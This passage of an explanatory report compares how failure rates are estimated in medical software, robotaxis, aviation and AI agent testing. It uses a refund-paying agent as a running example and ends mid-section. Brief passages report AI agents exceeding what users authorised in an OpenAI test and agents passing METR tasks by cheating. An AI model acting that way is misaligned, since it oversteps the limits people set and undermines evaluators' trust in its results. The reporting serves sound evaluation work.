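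IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, made this a rule in 2006. If a hazard could result from software departing from its specification, the maker had to assume a 100% probability of that malfunction. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, quotes a member of a German standards committee who followed the drafting and says the assumption was meant only for assigning a safety class, though some auditors have also used it to decide whether a device's risk was acceptable.

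Suppose a software error, instead of a worn part, makes the pump run too fast. If the maker assumes that this happens in every infusion, the alarm and the nurse are the only protection left:

P1 = 1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

The probability of death becomes 1 in 20,000 infusions, or 50 deaths per million. Nobody expects the pump to go wrong every time, but the calculation shows that the alarm and the nurse are not enough if the software is unreliable. Adding a mechanical flow limiter that fails 1 time in 10,000 brings the probability back to 1 in 200 million. These figures hold only if the safeguards fail independently of the software. If the same faulty program also controls the alarm, the alarm's failure probability must also be set to 1, which makes the risk a hundred times higher.

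A deployer can use the same reasoning for the agent. It could assume that the agent attempts a refund outside the policy in all 200,000 tasks a month. If a separate payment check misses 1 in 10,000 of these attempts, 20 such refunds would get through each month. This matches the vendor's figure without relying on any claim about the agent. The deployer instead needs strong evidence about the payment check, which is easier to get if the check applies fixed rules than if it uses another language model.

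A 2015 amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), changed how makers assign the classes. They now consider the risk that remains after safeguards outside the software:

- **Class A:** the software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Class B:** the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the possible injury is not serious.
- **Class C:** the remaining risk is unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

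Safeguards can include hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure. With the flow limiter, the pump's software might therefore move from class C to class A. The class determines how much work the maker has to do and document. For example, makers have to test software in every class against its requirements, but they need a detailed design for each unit only in class C. None of the classes corresponds to a failure rate.

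The amendment dropped the 100% wording, but according to the Johner Institute, makers must still assume a software failure probability of 1, and the standard now specifies that this applies when they determine the safety class. They can use more realistic probabilities when they estimate the device's risk.

In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the second edition of IEC 62304 might not be published until 2029. The working group had received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes a plan to replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, the higher covering classes B and C. An older draft, since withdrawn, kept the assumption that software fails with probability 1.

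### The case for and against refusing a number

Setting the probability of software failure to 1 prevents a maker from inventing a lower figure. Suppose the pump's estimated risk is a thousand times above the maker's limit. The maker could bring the estimate below the limit by writing that the software fails once in a million infusions. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take about 3 million representative infusions without a failure, which few makers could run before release. If the probability has to stay at 1, the maker must improve the safeguards instead.

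Experience with infusion pumps gives some support for this caution. *Infusion Pumps*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists software defects among the most common types of problem reported to the agency. Hospital reports are also an unreliable way to count these defects. The FDA's 2014 guidance on the pumps notes that makers had sometimes recorded the cause of a problem as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these cases to design problems. The guidance recommends that makers submit a safety assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by scientific evidence, that the pump deals adequately with its hazards. The case has to cover the whole system, including the user, the patient and any network the pump connects to.

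But a deployer that assumes a failure probability of 1 can't use the resulting risk estimates to compare two agents. Suppose one agent violates policy in 1 of 1,000 tasks and another in 1 of 10,000, and the same payment check misses 5% of violations. At 200,000 tasks a month, 10 violations would get past the check with the first agent and 1 with the second. If the deployer assumes that both agents always fail, it would estimate 10,000 for each.

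The rule also works badly for software with no separate safeguard. The Johner Institute gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication. If the maker assumes this happens almost every time, the risk will rarely be acceptable, however good the program is. The institute notes that user mistakes are also hard to predict, yet nobody assumes that users always make them. It suggests that makers who follow good practice, and whose tests run nearly all the relevant code, can assume a failure probability of 1 in 100 per use or lower. For software with a proven record, it suggests a probability at least ten times lower.

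Those figures are rules of thumb. Running every line of code does not show how often real inputs will trigger a defect. A failure rate no higher than 1 in 100 is easy to test for, though, since 299 representative uses without a failure support it at 95% confidence. The ISO guidance is compatible with this approach because it lets makers show that an uncertain probability is no higher than some value. A maker could assume the software will fail when choosing safeguards and use a tested bound when comparing designs.

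### Diagnostic AI gets numbers

Regulators do expect failure rates for one kind of medical software, diagnostic AI. A diagnostic product judges whether each patient has a particular disease, and its developers can compare those judgements with the patients' true diagnoses. They report sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

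In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist interpreting them. The trial behind the decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease, at ten American primary care sites. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software identified 173 of them. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621.

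| | Result | 95% confidence interval | Goal set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 81.9% to 91.7% | 85% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 86.9% to 91.8% | 82.5% |

Both results exceeded their goals, but the lower end of the sensitivity interval is below 85%, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity somewhat below the goal.

The software was wrong about 90 of 819 patients, an error rate of 11%. That is 1,100 times the agent vendor's claimed limit, yet the FDA found it acceptable. A false alarm leads to an appointment with an eye specialist, and a patient the software wrongly clears should be tested again a year later. Whether a failure probability is acceptable depends on what happens after a failure and on how well patients would fare without the product.

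The figures also depend on the reference standard, the method used to decide who has the disease. In this trial, expert readers graded wider and more detailed images than the software received. If those readers had wrongly labelled five healthy patients as diseased, and the software had cleared all five, its true sensitivity would have been 173 out of 193, or 89.6%. If the readers and the software had missed the same cases, the trial would have overstated the software's performance. Agent developers face the same problem when they use a language model to judge whether a task violated policy.

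The mix of patients matters even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. About 24% of the patients with usable results had more than mild disease, partly because the organisers recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar. At a clinic where only 5% have it, most of the alarms would be false:

| Per 1,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 211 | 44 |
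| Cases missed | 31 | 6 |
| False alarms | 79 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 73% | 31% |

Sensitivity can change too, because advanced disease is usually easier to see than early disease. The results also leave out patients for whom the software gave no answer. In the IDx-DR trial, the software could not use the images from about 4% of patients who had a reference result.

Finally, the benefit to patients depends on whether someone acts on the output. IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87.4%, but if half the patients it flags never see an eye specialist, only about 44% of those with the disease are both flagged and seen. When a doctor reads the image alongside the software, the doctor may correct its mistakes or come to trust it too much. A hospital cannot predict which will happen from the software's sensitivity alone, so developers need to test the doctor and the software together.

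### What the FDA asked for in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the FDA published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft of its recommendations for AI device applications. The draft covers a device's whole life, from design to maintenance, and includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of an AI product's purpose, performance and limits. The FDA later put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which has lower priority than the A-list.

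A trial result applies only to the version tested, which causes difficulties when developers want to update their software. To address this, the FDA lets a developer include a predetermined change control plan in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and how the changes could affect benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the developer can make the covered changes without a new application for each. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025 (FDA, 2025).

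For instance, a plan for a retinal product might allow a new camera if sensitivity and specificity stay above their goals on a new group of patients. Using the software to detect a different disease would require a new application. An agent vendor could similarly commit to repeating a fixed test before each release.

Van Vroonhoven explains that under ISO 14971 makers must keep collecting information about their devices and similar ones after release, without waiting for complaints. If the information reveals a new hazard, or shows that an estimated risk is no longer acceptable, the maker has to reassess the risk and may have to act on devices already in use.

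Devices built on generative AI produce open-ended output, so they are harder to test than IDx-DR, which gives one of two answers. A system that writes advice to patients can be wrong in many ways, some trivial and some dangerous, so its developer has to decide what counts as a failure before measuring sensitivity or any similar measure of performance.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices in August, with questions about risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. The paper received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the paper's two scales for assessing risk: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong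 output would be. The Chamber supports the scales but wants the FDA to refine them, and notes that these devices range from tools that inform patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The scales would clearly separate these two kinds, but neither measures how often a device is wrong.

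## Automated vehicles: what miles driven can show

Robotaxi companies can count their failures in ordinary use, which nuclear operators can't do for meltdowns. Their cars drive millions of miles a week, and American regulators require the companies to report crashes. Of the three regulated fields, driving is the most similar to the work of an agent that handles 200,000 tasks a month.

### The 275-million-mile test

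In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to show that they were no worse. Using the zero-failure bound with miles in place of tasks, they found that 95% confidence would require 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles.

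Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It drives millions of miles a week, so it must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. But those miles included fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a later case in Dallas, where a car hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the American death rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count these too.

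The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), looked at human drivers in four urban areas where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways. They counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This counts vehicles in fatal crashes, whereas the national rate counts people killed. The choice of benchmark changes the required distance by a factor of two:

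| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 285 million |

With one fatal crash, 271 million miles would be enough to show a rate below the city benchmark but not the national one. With two, the mileage would fall just short for the city benchmark and far short for the national one. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

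### Injuries

Injury crashes are far more common, so there is plenty of data on them. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

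| Outcome of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93 expected. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower than expected, at 88 against 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these, another driver may have run into the Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample of two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15.

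Teoh and colleagues reached similar results by a different method. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% interval: 60% to 75%), and its injury crash rate was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The study relied on Waymo for the mileage and most of the crash descriptions, so it is an independent analysis of largely the same kind of data.

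No one died in those 50 million miles, but average drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

Deaths have probably fallen along with serious crashes, but the 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't show that deaths have fallen about as much. That conclusion assumes that Waymo's remaining serious crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, and three crashes are too few to check this. A rare fault at high speed could add deaths while barely changing the injury count.

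### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but it reports a 71% reduction relative to human drivers in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. The reductions differ because the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.27, lower than Waymo's benchmark. Part of the gap arises because Waymo multiplies the police figures by about 1.5 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark, even though that comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that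 many drivers would never report.

Both benchmarks describe people as they drive now, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone. That is the right comparison for asking whether robotaxis make a city's roads safer. A regulator might instead ask whether the car drives as well as a sober, attentive person, and Waymo would do less well on that test. The crash rate for such drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

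Even within the same city, Waymo's cars and human drivers may use different roads. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. They had no data on how many miles were driven at each speed limit, so they could not tell how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets.

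Empty cars also complicate injury rates, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though it doesn't show exactly how much empty cars contribute to the drop in injury crashes.

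### Software versions and recalls

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. The company argues that splitting the record would weaken the statistics and that recent miles dominate the total, and more than 80% of the miles did come after 2024. But a passenger rides with the current release, which might cover 20 million miles before Waymo replaces it. Average drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over that distance, so a serious decline in safety would show up in the injury data. But even if the release had no deaths in 20 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, more than ten times the national rate.

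The crash comparison leaves out the failures behind Waymo's 2026 recalls. In June Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after its cars drove into freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). At least eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated its software on 6 November and that three more cars entered coned-off lanes within days. California barred Waymo from its freeways. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

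Waymo said that the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Even if the fault had caused some, Waymo's comparison would not have counted them, because it covers only surface streets. Similarly, an agent vendor who counts only harmed customers would miss every forbidden refund that a customer was happy to receive.

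A fix doesn't always work. Waymo finished installing an update in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

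### What the numbers in vehicle rules cover

Vehicle standards contain failure rates, but a reader can easily think a rate covers the whole car when it covers only one part of the risk.

| Rule | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Below 1 in 100 million per hour at the strictest level | Random hardware failures |
| ISO 21448 | None; the developer sets its own | Hazards that arise without a malfunction |
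| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | About 1 death in 10 million hours, as an indication | The automated driving system in use |
| UL 4600 | None | The safety argument for the whole vehicle |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Its hardware target applies to faults such as a memory chip failing with age. It sets no target failure rate for design faults in hardware or software, and instead prescribes how engineers should specify, review and test their work. A supplier could therefore meet the target of 1 in 100 million with a computer that runs badly flawed driving software.

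A car can also be dangerous when nothing has broken. For example, the camera might work perfectly while the software classifies a white lorry as sky. ISO 21448 covers such cases, along with foreseeable misuse. Under this standard, developers search for the conditions that trigger these hazards, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and set test targets to match. Almost every failure of an LLM agent belongs in this category, because the servers are usually working normally when the agent breaks a rule.

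EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in Europe. It suggests one death in 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion, based on European accident data, and lets manufacturers justify a different one. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the American rate. Showing that rate with a zero-failure test would take about 750 million miles.

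The UN's global rules on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, require manufacturers to provide a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and monitoring of vehicles in use, but they don't set a crash rate. Their benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

The US government sets no failure rate that automated driving must meet, and it doesn't approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. States can add permits, which is how California could close its freeways to Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for a company that volunteers its mileage. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS,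 2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. The developer states its claims, gives the argument and evidence for each, and has someone independent assess them. The developer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is on the road. If it claims that its cars recognise closed lanes, for example, every entry into a closed lane counts against that claim, even without a crash. Waymo likewise uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash comparison as a check afterwards.

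### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

For the most demanding targets, no feasible zero-failure test is long enough. The best-known example is in aviation, where a failure that would destroy an airliner must have an average probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Regulators based this limit on experience. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or about 1 in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each. Testing a system against that limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft.

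In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined three ways to establish that such software is reliable enough. They found that testing takes too long, as does tracking how reliability improves as engineers fix bugs, since the last bugs appear so rarely. Having several separately written versions of the program vote does not help either, because showing that they fail independently enough takes just as much testing.

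Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a program is that it has run for some time without failing, we should give it about an even chance of surviving that long again. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence about the next billion. Other evidence, such as good design or success with similar products, can help. But to support a failure probability of 1 in a billion with a feasible amount of testing, an assessor would need to be almost certain of that figure before testing began.

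Aviation avoids the problem by applying the failure probability to the aircraft system rather than to its software. Engineers calculate hardware failure rates and combine them in fault trees, while the software has to meet the objectives of the DO-178C standard. The strictest level requires developers to trace every requirement to code and tests, and to exercise each condition in the program's decisions. The standard does not convert this work into a failure rate. Airliners' safety record suggests that the approach works well for stable designs, but it can't catch every error in the specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor as specified, but its designers had expected too much of the pilots.

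The agent vendor can easily test a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but not a claim about rare disasters. Suppose the deployer wants to know that the agent will delete the deployer's customer database less than once in a thousand years. At 2.4 million tasks a year, that would take more than 7 billion representative tasks without a deletion. The deployer would do better to withhold permission to delete.

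### How earlier evidence can shorten a test

Between these extremes, other evidence can save a lot of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues revisited the 275-million-mile result in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), using Bayesian inference, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it with test results. The usual version requires assessors to judge how likely every possible failure rate is. They rarely have grounds for so much detail, and when the data contain few or no failures, the details they make up strongly affect the answer.

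Zhao and colleagues ask for less. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, because a simple, thoroughly verified backup system can bring it to a stop. The assessor says nothing about how bad the car might be otherwise. The method then assumes the least favourable possibility, which is that the remaining 10% of belief sits just above the human death rate, where testing has the most trouble exposing it. If p is the human rate and ε the rate the engineers aimed for, n miles without a death change the odds that the car is good enough:

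odds after = odds before × e^((p − ε)n)

The assessor begins with 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, means multiplying those odds by 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, more than the original 275 million.

The same arithmetic applies to the agent. After examining a fixed-rule payment check, a deployer might be 90% confident that forbidden refunds occur in at most 1 in a million tasks. It could then accept the vendor's claimed rate of 1 in 10,000 after about 7,500 tasks without a forbidden refund, instead of 30,000. With 10% initial confidence, it would need about 52,000. The lower requirement is justified only if the initial confidence rests on evidence other than the vendor's own claims, such as how often similar checks have later turned out to be sound.

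A failure greatly increases the number of miles this approach requires. If the target is 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs during the test, Zhao and colleagues' confident assessor needs 3.88 billion miles, while a Bayesian who starts by treating all rates as equally likely needs 1.15 billion.

They also warn against reusing a pessimistic assumption for a different question. Placing the doubt just above the human rate is the worst case for judging whether the car is better than that rate, but not for estimating how many deaths to expect. After 10 million clean miles, the assessor who started with 90% confidence in the car and kept this assumption would expect about 1.1 deaths per billion miles. The same initial beliefs allow an expectation of 4.0, because the remaining 10% could be placed on a much higher rate that so short a test might not reveal.

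Evidence from an older version raises similar difficulties. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) note that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of past use only from an identical system in identical conditions. They think this could reasonably be called too strict, since a small change seldom ruins a system's reliability. But partial confidence in an update can help surprisingly little. If the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed, then according to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles. One who is 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The assessor has only a comparison to go on for the new version, whereas there was direct evidence about the old version's design.

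Trends in disengagements can also mislead. A disengagement occurs when a human test driver takes over from the automation, or the automation hands over control. California has published companies' counts for years. Zhao and colleagues regard forecasts extrapolated from the falling numbers as useful for planning tests but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims. Disengagements become rarer when a company fixes common annoyances, chooses easier routes or tells its drivers to intervene less, without necessarily changing how often the car would kill someone. Similarly, the share of an agent's tasks that staff have to correct could fall from 5% to 1% while the rate of forbidden refunds stayed the same.

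## Failure rates measured by testing AI agents

Agents are much easier to test in bulk than cars, because a vendor can run many copies at once in a simulated business where no real money moves. Turning the count of failures into a rate is routine statistics, but it is harder to tell whether the same rate will hold across the deployer's 200,000 tasks a month.

### From tasks to an upper bound

Suppose the vendor wants to measure how often its agent pays a refund outside the written policy. It picks N = 30,000 tasks at random from the deployer's recent records and recreates each one in a copy of the customer database. It runs the agent once per task, with the tools and instructions it has in real use, and saves the traces. A judge, either a person or another language model, checks each trace and the final state of the database against the policy. The result is k failures in N tasks.

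The observed rate is k/N, but the true rate could easily be higher. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which two statisticians introduced in 1934, allows for this. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

P(k or fewer failures in N tasks, if each fails with probability p) = 0.05

When k is zero, the left side is (1 − p)^N, and solving for p gives the zero-failure bound. For larger k, the left side is a sum of binomial probabilities, and statistical software can solve the equation.

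| Failures in 30,000 tasks | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Violations a month at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 52 |
| 10 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,800 | 113 |

With three failures, the vendor has observed exactly the rate it claims, but to show that the agent fails on at most 1 in 10,000 tasks, it would need to run about 77,500 tasks with only three failures. It also can't fix the cause of the three failures and then report zero, because the repaired agent is a new version that needs its own test.

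A measured failure rate of zero is hard to interpret without the number of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a language model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what the user authorised. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. With 100 independent runs, the upper bound on Astra's failure rate would be 3%, and with 10,000 it would be 0.03%. A hundred runs would be enough to show a large improvement over 48%, but they would give almost no evidence on whether the rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

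Real tests involve more manual work than the refund example suggests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Staff first adjust the agent's software using a small set of practice tasks, then launch six runs on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The infrastructure often breaks, and some tasks need repair. Staff also look for runs in which the agent passed by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks. Even if all 1,000 runs were independent and successful, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330.

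### One attempt or several

Developers often run each task several times, and they can then report very different success rates for the same agent. One common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while another, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older result for OpenAI's GPT-4o on simulated retail customer service, where it succeeded on a single attempt 61% of the time but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time.

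If the eight attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. It was much higher because the agent reliably succeeds on some tasks and reliably fails on others. METR saw the same pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, six attempts per task give these results:

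| | With METR's pattern | If every attempt were an independent coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of six succeeds | 66% | 98% |
| All six succeed | 34% | 2% |

The middle row is relevant to a programmer who runs an agent six times and keeps the version that passes the tests. A deployer whose agent pays refunds unattended can't choose among attempts, because the first one moves the money.

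The pattern also reduces how much evidence repeated runs provide. If developers run each task m times and ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same task, then N runs are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the GPT-5 example ρ is about two-thirds, so six runs on a task are worth about 1.4. With the same correlation, a vendor that runs 3,000 refund tasks ten times each has the equivalent of about 4,300 independent tasks. If none of them failed, the bound is 1 in 1,400, which allows 140 violations a month. Rare policy violations may be more or less correlated than failures on hard programming tasks, but the vendor can avoid the problem by spending its 30,000 runs on 30,000 different tasks. Tasks built from one template cause the same trouble even if each has a different customer name.

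Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two agent benchmarks. They turned off random sampling where the providers allowed it, but results still varied between runs, which they attributed to causes such as rounding differences and changes in server load. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and overall reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

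Their reliability scores measure how consistently an agent gets the same result on a task, not how likely it is to fail. For each task, they calculate consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of five scores only 0.36. The scores are useful for predicting whether an agent will repeat an earlier result, but a deployer can't multiply them by 200,000 to estimate the number of failures.

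Rabanser and colleagues also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Some language models did noticeably worse on the new wordings, though most performed well despite injected technical faults such as tool errors. A vendor that tests only with neatly written requests could therefore miss failures that real customers would trigger.

### Longer tasks and time horizons

Agents usually do worse as tasks get longer, since they have more chances to make a mistake and more earlier work to keep track of. Khanal and colleagues measured the decline by testing ten open-source language models on 396 tasks in three fields, for a total of 23,392 runs. In software engineering, the average score, which included partial credit for finished parts of a task, fell from 0.90 on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell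 only from 0.74 to 0.71. Because the decline differs so much between fields, no standard factor can convert a failure rate on short tasks into one for long tasks.

The researchers also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently and starts calling tools in a disorganised way. The most capable agents had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, because they attempted more ambitious plans. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps did not improve scores on long tasks for any of the ten language models.

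METR summarizes the effect of task length in a single number, the time horizon. It estimates how long human experts need for each task and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data in October, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. To succeed four times in five instead of half the time, this agent therefore needs tasks about a tenth as long.

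It is tempting to follow the same curve down to 1 failure in 10,000. METR's curve has the form

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success declines. The two horizons for Opus 4.6 imply that b is about 0.6. The 99% horizon would then be 19 seconds, and the 99.99% horizon would be less than a hundredth of a second. No task is that short. The calculation shows that a curve fitted mainly to how agents move from usually succeeding to usually failing can't describe very rare failures. METR itself declines to publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

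The horizons for recent language models are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the test has few very long tasks and that many of their human times are guesses. In the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one error in the analysis lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

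Outside analysts have found further problems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly change how fast they double. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

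METR published a larger set of measurements in November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most of the human times in this set are also estimates. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

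A time horizon also measures a different kind of failure from the one in the vendor's claim. An agent that stops to ask for help fails METR's task but does no harm, and it could also complete a task while making a forbidden refund.

### Tasks unlike the deployer's

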